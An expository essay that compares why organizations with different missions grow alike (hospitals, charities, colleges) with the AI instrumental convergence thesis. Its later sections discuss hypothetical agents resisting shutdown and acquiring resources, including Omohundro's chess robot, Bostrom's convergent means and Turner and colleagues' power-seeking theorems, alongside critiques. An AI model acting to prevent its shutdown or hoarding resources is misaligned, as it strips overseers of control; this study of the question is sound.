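# Why organizations with different missions come to behave alike, and what it implies for AI agents

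## What is to be explained, and five possible explanations

Organizations with different purposes often have similar structures and behave in similar ways. Universities, charities, government agencies and companies nearly all have boards, auditors, personnel departments and strategic plans. Sociologists have proposed several causes, including competition, outside pressure, imitation and common training. Another possible explanation comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who separately argued that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, serve almost any purpose. Both lines of work are now relevant to AI agents, which companies are using for many different tasks and which may also come to act alike.

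American hospitals are a convenient case. A nonprofit hospital is supposed to serve its community, is exempt from tax for that reason, and may not have shareholders. A for-profit hospital is supposed to earn a return for its owners. Yet according to *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* (Patel and Cadman, Brookings, 2026), two such hospitals in the same market give broadly the same care to broadly the same patients. Even charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who qualify for assistance, comes to the same 1.2% at the typical general hospital of either kind. In 2022, according to the AAMC, an association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, 28.3% of for-profit and 29.9% of nonprofit general hospitals offered psychiatric services, and 59.5% and 64.1% had birthing rooms. The association has an interest in showing that nonprofits do more, which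 makes these small gaps stronger evidence that the two kinds of hospital behave alike.

Other gaps are wider. When Patel and Cadman matched hospitals on size, patient mix and teaching role, the tax-exempt ones provided roughly 36% more charity care, invested about twice as much in land and buildings, and held around six times as much cash. Horwitz told a congressional subcommittee that nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and 4.2 points less likely to offer profitable ones (*Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz*, 2025). Nonprofit hospitals also have larger boards with weaker incentives, and their chief executives' pay depends less on performance, according to the working paper *Control Without Ownership*. The likeness to be explained is therefore partial, and stronger in some kinds of conduct than in others.

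### Terms

- *Mission*, or final goal: what an organization or agent is for. Treating the sick is a mission, and a healthy bank balance is a means to it.
- *Organizational field*: the organizations that make up one recognized area of activity, with their suppliers, customers, funders and regulators. The hospital field takes in insurers and the government health programmes as well as hospitals.
- *Similarity*: a high level of likeness at one moment.
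- *Convergence*: the process of becoming more alike over time.
- *Isomorphism*: the sociologists' word for organizations coming to resemble others that face the same conditions.

Convergence means becoming more alike over time, so organizations can be similar without having converged. Two hospitals that opened last year from the same plans, for example, were alike from the start. Horwitz reports from several decades of data that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals have consistently offered different mixes of services. That finding is hard to reconcile with steady convergence, however similar the two kinds look in a single year.

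Organizations with matching organization charts may also work differently in practice. An organization may adopt an expected structure or rule without changing what it does, which sociologists call *decoupling*.

### The sociologists' question

The term "isomorphism" came into this literature from human ecology, which studies human communities by analogy with plant and animal populations. Amos Hawley, the sociologist who did most to develop that approach, held that units facing the same environmental conditions tend to take on the same form. In 1977 Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied ecological reasoning to organizations. They asked why there are so many kinds of organizations, and answered largely that forms suited to their conditions survive while others die out. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the history of the idea, Powell (2023) recalls that Rosabeth Kanter, then at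 Yale, was the first to use "isomorphism" in print in its later institutional sense.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell made the word famous in a 1983 paper. They were young professors at Yale who had each studied an industry that lost its variety. According to Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied New England theatres that once put on both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare, and later standardized their programmes into popular or elite fare; Powell had studied family publishing houses that became specialized arms of large corporations. Their paper reversed the ecologists' question. The abstract, as reprinted in DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, begins by asking "What makes organizations so similar?" They answered that the main force behind bureaucracy had moved from the competitive market to the state and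 the professions. They also described a paradox: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them."

DiMaggio and Powell separated *competitive* isomorphism, which market pressure produces, from *institutional* isomorphism, which it does not. Powell later compressed the whole scheme into 75 words, and the compressed version has a conditional form that summaries often lose. Where competition is fierce and organizations live or die by performance, those in the same niche will become similar for that reason alone. Where competition is weaker, organizations may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one further condition holds:

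- they answer to the same formal or informal regulation (*coercive* isomorphism);
- success is ambiguous or hard to predict, so that copying others looks like a safe course (*mimetic* isomorphism);
- professions are active in them, with their own training and certification (*normative* isomorphism).

Much of this pressure works through *legitimacy*, which an organization has when outsiders regard it as a proper organization of its kind. A hospital that treats patients well might still worry its lenders if it has no ethics committee.

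The three institutional forms rarely occur alone. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants work at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. In Harrison's account, the station had reason to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, which is coercive pressure. It was also uncertain about its future, and staff in its industry moved between employers and carried their habits with them. The consultants recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET came to resemble other broadcasters. This one case doesn't show how much each pressure contributed.

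Hospitals are a less clear example. David Cutler and Jill Horwitz wrote in 2000, in a passage that the campaign group PESP (2026) quotes, that when a hospital converts to for-profit ownership, its nonprofit competitors react by consolidating and copying its billing practices. The nonprofits that copy may simply be responding to competition, since there is little uncertainty about a billing method that visibly brings in money.

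DiMaggio and Powell's claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that they wanted to explain convergence without relying on the market, and did not claim that convergence was more important than divergence. Powell himself has since been hard on the original paper. As a reviewer today, he would complain, among other things, that coercive isomorphism sounds much like the older idea of resource dependence, and that the paper doesn't explain what happens when the three mechanisms conflict.

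### The claim from AI

A fifth explanation comes from outside sociology. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that these tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name and form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

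In "instrumental convergence," "convergence" means having similar intermediate aims, not becoming more alike over time. Two agents that never met, built a century apart, would fit the thesis if both sought resources. Bostrom writes that the intermediate aims are predictable but the specific actions are not, since a clever agent may find routes to those aims that nobody has thought of. DiMaggio and Powell, by contrast, were explaining similar forms and practices. The instrumental thesis might explain why a hospital and a television station both want money in reserve, but it doesn't explain why both have a vice-president for strategy.

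### What an AI agent is

A *language model* is a computer program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, on an enormous body of text. At each step they change the numbers slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers.

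An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions to carry out a task. Most current agents are built around a tuned language model with a set of tools. The model is given a description of the situation, such as the contents of a file or web page, and chooses a next step, such as running a program or placing an order. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. An agent's operator is the person or company that puts it to work. The task or purpose that the developer and operator gave the agent is the closest thing it has to a mission, though it may not be a final goal in Bostrom's sense.

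Anyone who has an AI model's file can copy the model, which nobody can do with an organization such as a hospital. Several companies can also build products on one base model. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many decision makers rely on the same or closely similar models. Similarity is also easier to measure in agents than in organizations. A researcher can put the same question to two agents separately, many times over, and estimate their *agreement rate*, the probability that both give the same answer.

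### Five mechanisms

DiMaggio and Powell's four kinds of isomorphism apply to AI agents with small changes, and the instrumental thesis adds a fifth mechanism. Each of the five has a different cause, so a different change would be needed to remove the similarity it produces.

| Mechanism | What causes the similarity | What would remove it | Example among organizations | What it could look like among AI agents |
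|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental pressure | The same means serves each agent's own goal, whatever that goal is | Goals or situations in which the means is useless, or a design that counteracts the tendency | Any hospital needs cash to pay its staff, whoever owns it | A coding agent and a travel-booking agent both preserve their login, since neither can finish without it |
| Selection | Organizations or agents of other kinds fail or lose their place | Shelter from failure, such as an endowment or a lack of rivals | Hospitals with high costs close, and those that remain have low costs | Customers drop expensive agents, and the cheap ones remain |
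| Coercion | Those on whom the organization or agent depends impose it | An end to the demand, or another source of support | WNET, in Harrison's account, under pressure not to offend Washington | A platform admits only agents that log every purchase |
| Imitation | Each copies what it sees others do, usually under uncertainty | Good evidence about what works, or no view of the others | A college unsure how to recruit students copies a better-known college | An agent unsure of a fair price follows the prices other agents have posted |
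| Shared training | A common formation: the same schools and professions, or the same data, base model and tuning | Different schools, or different data and models | Managers with the same degree bring the same methods to a charity and a bank | Two companies' agents share a base model and make the same mistake |

The strength of a mechanism can vary with mission, even within one field. Takeover is one way selection acts on badly run hospitals, and *Control Without Ownership* reports that nonprofits with poor financial performance are half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. A nonprofit can therefore stay different, or inefficient, for longer.

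### Conduct that pays here and conduct that pays almost anywhere

Suppose a nonprofit and a for-profit hospital in the same city both expand heart surgery and close psychiatric beds. The reason may be that both have the same insurers, which pay well for heart surgery and badly for psychiatry. This explanation is simpler than supposing that their missions made no difference because heart surgery is a useful means to any mission. If the insurers changed their rates, both hospitals might well change course without changing their missions.

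Some evidence suggests that an organization's surroundings affect its behaviour in this way. Horwitz reports that nonprofit and government hospitals are less likely to offer unprofitable services, and more likely to offer profitable ones, in markets where for-profit hospitals have a larger share of admissions. The Lown Institute, a health policy group that ranks American hospitals, found that charity care spending differed far more between states than between nonprofits and for-profits. It points to state policy, especially on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

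The instrumental thesis is a larger claim, because it covers a range of environments as well as a range of goals. Bostrom's example of filing a tax return shows the difference, although he uses it to argue that "drive" is a misleading word. Filing is useful to people with almost any goal, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of their plans, but it is useful only in a society with a tax authority. Staying in existence is a much better candidate for the thesis, because an agent with plans for the future usually needs to be there to carry them out, whatever rules it lives under.

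Even the better candidates depend to some degree on circumstances. Bostrom allows that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and he says the strategic side is poorly understood. Cash is useful for almost any goal, yet among 89 hospitals that converted from tax-exempt to taxable status between 2012 and 2017, Patel and Cadman found that cash fell by roughly $20 million in the first year, about 60% of what the typical converting hospital had held. They present this as a description, not proof of cause, because hospitals choose whether to convert. Still, it suggests that the size of a reserve depends a good deal on whether anyone has the right to take the money out.

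Agents with different goals doing the same thing in one setting is weak evidence for the instrumental thesis. For example, twenty AI agents with different tasks might all build up large credit balances on the same trading platform. If the platform gives priority to accounts with large balances, that rule may fully explain the hoarding. Moving the agents to a platform without the rule would be a fairer test, but if they still hoarded credits, it might be only because they all run on the same base model.

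## How alike organizations with different missions are

How alike organizations look depends on which organizations and which features one compares. Large companies and large charities now have many of the same documents, while American liberal arts colleges became less alike during the 1970s and early 1980s. A nonprofit hospital may have much in common with a for-profit hospital and very little with a nonprofit theatre.

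### Documents and management vocabulary

The widest comparison is of formal documents. In *The Pyramid of Nonprofit Responsibility*, Pope, Bromley and colleagues (2018) collected 196 earlier studies that reported what share of a group of companies or nonprofits had a particular kind of document in a particular year. They tracked six kinds. Mission statements, vision statements and strategic plans cover an organization's purpose and how it plans to achieve it. Statements of core values, codes of ethics and communications about social responsibility cover how it should behave while doing so.

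Across the surveys, adoption rose over time among both companies and nonprofits for nearly every document, and the two sectors' rates were converging or looked likely to. The exception was mission statements among nonprofits, where adoption had levelled off at about 90% by the mid-2000s and there were no earlier surveys for comparison. Adoption now averages roughly 80% in both sectors. Nonprofits had been ahead on mission and vision statements, and companies on statements of core values. Companies have therefore moved towards nonprofits as well as nonprofits towards companies, which complicates the common complaint that charities are turning into businesses.

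Codes of conduct spread quickly among the 45 American state-level nonprofits that Bromley and Orchard studied. Pope and colleagues report that none of them had a code around 1990, five had one in 2000 and more than 25 had one in 2011.

However, the companies and nonprofits in the pooled surveys are not directly comparable. The companies were very large, such as those in the Fortune 500, while the nonprofits were much more mixed. Some surveys relied on respondents to report whether a document existed, and others relied on finding it on a website or in an annual report. Pope and colleagues therefore ran a second check in early 2017, applying the same rules to the websites of the 100 largest American companies by revenue and the 100 largest charities by private donations.

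| Document found on the website | Companies | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | 72% | 91% |
| Vision statement | 36% | 52% |
| Statement of core values | 77% | 43% |
| Social responsibility communications | 92% | 58% |
| Code of ethics | 97% | 37% |

All five gaps were statistically significant, and Pope and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". They suggest that each sector advertises what outsiders might doubt, and that people take a charity's good intentions for granted but not a company's. Another explanation for the gap in ethics codes is that since 2003 the American securities regulator has required public companies to have a code or explain why they don't.

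Websites also show only what organizations choose to publish. Pope and colleagues left strategic plans out of the second check because charities often publish theirs and companies rarely do, probably to keep them from competitors. In both halves of the study, they recorded only whether a document existed. Two organizations with mission statements may have little else in common, and an organization with a strategic plan may ignore it.

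Management techniques have spread in a similar way. Companies, universities and city councils can all use a "balanced scorecard", which tracks several kinds of performance at once. An investment bank and a military brigade can both run "360-degree" reviews, in which superiors, subordinates and peers assess each person. Pope and colleagues point out that such techniques are very generic. The techniques probably spread so easily because they have little to do with any particular mission.

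According to Hersberger‐Langloh, Stühlinger and Schnurbein (2021), in *Institutional isomorphism and nonprofit managerialism*, nonprofits have increasingly adopted business-like practices. Some researchers think these practices pull nonprofits away from their missions, while others find that they improve performance.

### The same legal form or the same industry

An organization can copy documents more easily than it can change its hierarchy. In *Structural Isomorphism in Australian Non-profit Organizations*, Leiter (2005) studied the nonprofits in a random sample of Australian employers from 2001–2002 to see whether they resembled one another in structure. Nonprofits depend heavily on their funders, often have unclear goals and uncertain methods, and increasingly employ professional managers and consultants. On DiMaggio and Powell's account, each of these should push them towards the same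 form.

Leiter found "surprisingly little" isomorphism, and it did not vary much with dependence, uncertainty or contact with experts, the factors expected to produce it.

The theory may be wrong, but Leiter suggested that the nonprofit sector might be the wrong group to look at. The pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described work through contact between organizations, and a nonprofit hospital shares its technology, suppliers, regulators and rivals mainly with other hospitals, whoever owns them. The idea of a nonprofit sector is also fairly new. Leiter cites the historian Peter Dobkin Hall, who traced it to the 1950s, when large American foundations were under political attack and wanted to present themselves and other tax-exempt bodies as serving the public. Organizations in such a new category may not have had time to become alike.

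Leiter tested this directly in a later study, using a random sample of Australian organizations. He compared how alike nonprofits were across all industries with how alike organizations were within one industry, whatever their legal form. The features he compared included the number of management levels and the number of people who report directly to the chief executive. Organizations in the same industry were more alike, especially in health care. One weakness is that the survey covered workplaces, so it could include two branches that were alike because they belonged to the same organization.

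American evidence on boards supports the same conclusion. Researchers writing in Nonprofit Quarterly compared the boards of nonprofits in six cities in 1931, 1961 and 1991. The boards' composition varied by period and city, but most clearly between eight fields of activity, such as health.

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals belong to an industry where Leiter found especially strong similarity, so their likeness is weaker evidence of similarity between organizations whose daily work differs, such as a hospital and a theatre.

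### Which sector yields most to outside pressure

Frumkin and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Institutional isomorphism and public sector organizations*, measured how far government bodies, businesses and nonprofits give way to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. They did not measure how alike the organizations were. Researchers had usually treated government as a source of such pressure on other organizations. Using the National Organizations Study, an American survey, Frumkin and Galaskiewicz found that government organizations were more susceptible than the others to all three kinds. The effects on businesses and nonprofits were "more sporadic".

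Being susceptible to outside pressure doesn't necessarily make organizations alike. Two agencies that yield readily to different authorities could end up less alike than two that resist. Frumkin and Galaskiewicz's comparison of sectors suggests that government bodies under the same authority should be more alike than companies in a comparable position, but it can't establish that by itself.

Later experiments show that individual public employees respond to such pressure. *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices* (Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2018) reports eight randomized trials with 764 Italian public workers. In each trial, participants were told how well two options performed and chose between them. Some also learned that a higher authority, their best-performing peers or their professional network preferred one of the two.

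When the options performed equally well, participants leaned towards the recommended one, and they tended to do so even when the researchers told them in words that it was inferior. When they had to work out from figures that it was inferior, the recommendation no longer led them to choose it. Some said in interviews afterwards that they trusted whoever had made the recommendation, or guessed that the option had merits missing from the performance information. That is a fairly reasonable way to treat advice from a well-informed source. The trials included no company or charity staff, so they don't show that public employees are more easily swayed than anyone else.

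### Colleges that grew less alike

The best counter-example is Kraatz and Zajac's (1996) *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, which followed 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States from 1971 to 1986. These colleges shared a strong norm of teaching the liberal arts and not training people for particular jobs, and they had prestigious examples to copy. They also faced growing market pressure as students' preferences changed. Institutional theory would predict that they would hold to the norm and become more alike.

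Many colleges broke the norm by adding professional and vocational teaching, and as a group they became less alike over the fifteen years. They generally didn't copy the most prestigious colleges. Students' preferences and local economic and demographic conditions strongly predicted which changes occurred. Breaking the norm didn't harm enrolment or survival, and often helped.

Kraatz and Zajac's study is stronger evidence about convergence than most of the studies that found similarity, because it followed the same colleges over time, whereas Leiter had only a single survey. Their last finding is a particular problem for institutional theory, because if a college loses nothing by looking improper, it isn't clear why legitimacy should constrain it.

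Still, Kraatz and Zajac tracked changes only in what colleges taught. A college could add accounting to its curriculum and also acquire the same planning office and strategic plan as everyone else. Pope and colleagues found no surveys of strategic plans among nonprofits from before the mid-1990s, so their evidence can't settle whether that happened to these colleges.

The other limit is that the result depends on which organizations are compared. If only half of the liberal arts colleges add business degrees, the colleges become less like one another, but those that changed become more like the large universities that offered such degrees all along. Michigan State University's *Are liberal arts colleges disappearing?* (2012) describes liberal arts colleges as continuing to redefine their historical missions or disappearing altogether. If that is right, the colleges may have been growing less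 alike while also becoming harder to distinguish from other institutions.

*The New Institutionalism*, a working paper on the worldwide growth of private higher education, reports many similarities between the public and private sectors, which institutional theory explains well. It also reports that the growth of the private sector has brought a good deal of diversity, which the theory tends to miss.

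### Why the same pressure can push either way

In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert argues on theoretical grounds that DiMaggio and Powell's three mechanisms, and a fourth he adds, competition, can each make institutions more alike or less alike. He says researchers have found plenty of both outcomes, but he doesn't estimate how often each happens. His argument is useful because he tries to identify the conditions that lead to each.

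| Mechanism | Institutions become more alike when | They stay different or grow apart when |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A strong outsider wants its own model in place, and the existing institutions have lost credit | The outsider prefers a difference, or lacks the local support to impose its model |
| Attraction, often through shared professional training | Decision makers have similar ideas about what works | They judge by different standards, or the model would fit badly with the institutions around it |
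| Imitation under uncertainty | Those concerned see the model as legitimate | They see it as alien |
| Competition | Rivals sell a standard product and compete on cost | Rivals can offer different products and find niches |

His examples show that the effect of power depends heavily on the conditions. After the Second World War, the United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan, which brought their institutions closer to its own. Colonial powers were also stronger than their colonies, but they gave them institutions quite unlike those at home, particularly in the political rights they allowed, because they had no interest in making the institutions alike. Imitation can also fail to make institutions alike. German lawmakers in the early twentieth century rejected proposals for an estate tax on the British model mainly because they thought it foreign to Germany, regardless of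 its economic effects.

Most of these cases concern states. Beckert replies that there is no evidence that the mechanisms work altogether differently in organizations. This is a fairly weak defence, because few people may have checked. His account of competition does fit the liberal arts colleges, though. A college can survive by offering a programme that suits local students while its rivals elsewhere survive by offering something else.

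The argument risks explaining too much. If every mechanism can produce either result, a researcher can find a condition to fit any outcome after the fact. Beckert admits that his conditions are still "relatively vague". They would be most useful if researchers specified them before looking at the outcome.

### Missions that move

In all these comparisons, organizations are assumed to have different missions and to keep them. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, tested whether an organization's mission shifts towards those of its contacts. They used a panel of public charities in Minneapolis–St Paul that began with interviews at 229 organizations in 1980–81. For the 155 still in the panel in 1996 with usable data, they coded the activities and client groups named in each mission statement. They also asked managers which other panel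 members they exchanged information with, which they shared staff, clients or facilities with, and where they personally knew someone.

Their model estimates the chance that an organization will name a given activity or client group four years later. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P(Y_{ik,t+4}=1)=\Lambda\Big(a+b_1\sum_j W_{ij}Y_{jk,t}+b_2Y_{ik,t}+gX_{i,t}\Big)$$

Here $Y_{ik,t}$ is 1 if organization $i$ names item $k$ in year $t$, and 0 otherwise. $W_{ij}$ is the share of organization $i$'s ties that go to organization $j$, with closer ties counting for more, so the sum is the weighted share of $i$'s contacts that name the item. $X$ covers other influences, such as age, size and sources of funding, and $\Lambda$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient of interest is $b_1$. If it is positive, organizations tend to take up what their contacts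 already name, even after accounting for what they had named before.

Koch and colleagues found that the mission statements of an organization's contacts predicted later changes in its own. Organizations changed more than their wording, because stated missions also matched what they reported doing, though more closely in some fields than in others. The correlation between naming an activity in a mission statement and reporting it was about 0.8 for culture and for recreation, but only about 0.3 for education and for legal work.

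The study's design can't fully separate influence from shared circumstances. Two charities that refer clients to each other may both notice a rise in homelessness and both add housing to their missions. Koch and colleagues also studied only organizations that lasted, so their results may not hold for charities that closed. And organizations became more like their own contacts, not more like nonprofits in general, so a city's charities could form several clusters that each grow more alike internally without moving closer to one another.

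The Conversation's *What the staff does matters more than what's in an organization's mission* describes a study, apparently this one, in which nonprofits rarely changed their formal mission statements. When they did, it was most often because of collaboration with peers. Even slow change could matter over decades. Leiter points out that one justification for having nonprofits is that they meet the varied needs of minorities, which governments neglect because they answer to majorities. If nonprofits' missions become alike, they will meet fewer of those needs.

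Wording can also change without the mission changing. ProPublica recently contacted hundreds of American nonprofits that had removed or toned down language about diversity and inclusion in the mission statements on their tax forms. Nearly all declined to discuss the changes in depth, and three said they had made the changes before Donald Trump's second election, as part of routine planning. The National Association of Community Health Centers said that the statement on its tax form was different from its actual mission, which had not changed. It had a reason to reassure its supporters, but if that was true, a researcher who read only the tax forms would wrongly conclude that its mission had changed.

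## Instrumental pressure: why different goals could call for the same means

Instrumental pressure could make two organizations behave alike even if neither had changed its mission or heard of the other. For example, a hospital and a shipping company both keep cash in reserve, one to pay nurses through a bad month and the other to buy fuel. The instrumental convergence thesis extends this idea to agents with almost any goal.

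### The argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made the case with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent a shutdown even if it has no fear of death. More space, time, matter and energy would also help it play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from other people.

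He later reduced each tendency to one conditional sentence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the sentence for resources is roughly that if you want to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more. Whether more resources would help depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goal, and they may not.

Put together from Omohundro and Bostrom, the argument runs:

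1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It is good at finding and choosing actions that further that goal.
3. Certain means, such as survival and resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.
4. Pursuing those means usually costs the agent less, by its own standard, than they are worth to it.
5. So agents with many different final goals will probably pursue those means.

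Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis omits the premise about cost, though he discusses costs at length elsewhere in the paper. He pairs the argument with the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. Even a very intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If all intelligent agents ended up with the same final goal, their similar conduct would need no instrumental explanation.

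Bostrom lists five means that he thinks most agents would have reason to pursue, and he allows exceptions to all of them.

| Means | Why it would help with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The agent is software with exact copies, so losing one copy matters little |
| Keeping the same final goals | A later self with the same goals will go on pursuing them | Others will deal only with an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a goal |
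| Better reasoning and information | Better decisions | Reliable advice is at hand and learning is expensive |
| Better technology | More results from the same inputs | Getting it and learning to use it cost more than it brings in |
| Resources | They are useful for almost any project | Rivals have already taken everything within reach |

Even a modest goal might lead to unlimited acquisition. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. The example depends heavily on those two conditions, which few real organizations would meet.

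### Four outcomes and a hub

Bostrom doesn't say how wide his "wide range" of goals is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the idea precise for *Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. Turner and colleagues held the environment fixed and asked which actions are best for most reward functions.

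A small example shows the reasoning. From a starting point, an agent can go left to outcome A and stay there for good. Or it can go right to a hub, and from there to outcome B, C or D, where it also stays. It cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the values of the four outcomes come independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best of the four, and the agent should go left only if the best one is A:

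$$P(\text{hub is the best move})=P\big(\max(v_B,v_C,v_D)>v_A\big)=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

Moving to the hub is therefore best for three goals in four, although the agent places no value on the hub itself. If the hub leads to $n$ outcomes, the share is $n/(n+1)$.

The example also shows how agents can use the same means for different ends. If we draw two agents' goals independently from this distribution, the agents make the same first move with probability 5/8 but reach the same outcome with probability only 1/4. With 99 outcomes behind the hub, those probabilities would be about 98% and 1%.

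Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability, across many possible goals, to get what it wants from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward it can collect from state $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

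### What the symmetry assumption does

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require independent values. Four different numbers, say 10, 4, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The largest number falls on A in six of these and behind the hub in the other 18, whichever four numbers are used. "Most" goals favour the hub in the sense that, for every goal, most of its rearrangements favour the hub.

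The general result applies to environments where, roughly, the options one move leaves open include a copy of the options the other leaves open, once some states have swapped labels. At least as many rearrangements then favour the move with more options as favour the other. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in one toy environment, and showed that more symmetry of this kind makes the tendency stronger.

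Shutdown is the main application. In a model of the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays at "game over" for good, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

Counting rearrangements doesn't show how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. In their discussion, they also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the four-outcome example, the result changes a lot when goals are not spread evenly.

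| How the agents' goals are spread | Share for which the hub is the best move |
|---|---|
| All four values come independently from the same distribution | 3/4 |
| B, C and D always have the same value as each other, and that value is as likely to be below A's as above it | 1/2 |
| A's value is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 1 | 3/8 |
| Developers train the agents so that nine in ten value A most | 1/10 |

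The 3/8 arises because half the time A's value is above 1, so A is certain to be the best. The other half of the time, A is the best in one case out of four.

A penalty for going to the hub has a similar effect. If the four values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and going to the hub subtracts $c$ from the value the agent gets, the hub is the best move for a share $\tfrac{3}{4}-c+\tfrac{1}{4}c^4$ of goals. A penalty of 0.25 lowers the share to almost exactly half.

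The theorems also cover only agents that choose perfectly in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems rarely choose perfectly. Nor does the best move always lead to more power. In one of their environments, moving to the more powerful state is best for only one goal in three, because it is a detour for the rest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, so the mathematics gives more support for survival as a shared means than for hoarding.

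### Do different goals also call for different means?

Gallow begins his criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* with the premise about cost. He writes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. So a rational agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk.

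In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. On the natural account, a means promotes a goal by making success more probable. He argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

Gallow then gives an agent random desires, without favouring any outcome in advance, and works out what it would rationally do. For any two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either one, because every possible agent that would rather save than spend has a counterpart with the opposite preference. The hub example is consistent with this, since exactly half of all goals favour A over B. Most goals favour going to the hub because three of the four complete plans start there. Gallow gets a similar result from a game in which an agent can take each day's prize and stop, or wait for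 the next day's. Nearly all random desires favour waiting on the first day.

Gallow disagrees with defenders about what this implies. An agent that leans towards having more choices later need not lean towards survival. Suppose it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it lives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will usually favour playing. Gallow finds a lean towards acts with more certain results, and in many cases towards keeping one's present desires. But he sees no reason to think that resources generally make results more certain. Becoming more intelligent may make them less certain, since an agent can't easily foresee what its improved self will choose.

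Even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow calls Bostrom's thesis "mostly false" because, for most of the means Bostrom lists, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them. That seems too strong, since Bostrom claimed a tendency across many situations, and some decisions that go the other way don't refute a tendency. Gallow's better point is that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. Without one, it is hard to say how wide Bostrom's "wide range of situations" is.

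Defenders can also reply that random desires are a strange test. Gallow's random agent is as likely to desire the world in which it is destroyed in the third round as any other. But a travel-booking agent's goal is to make bookings, and very few of the plans in which it is destroyed early produce any.

### How far ignorance of goals can take a prediction

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defence. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* open to it, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected value, that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, and that it cares which outcome occurs.

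If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent like this is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival fits this account well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have had anyway by staying alive and doing nothing.

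Gallow objected that on some definitions of power, the claim that power is valuable is a tautology and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they show that agents would take risks for power and cover specific means such as survival and information.

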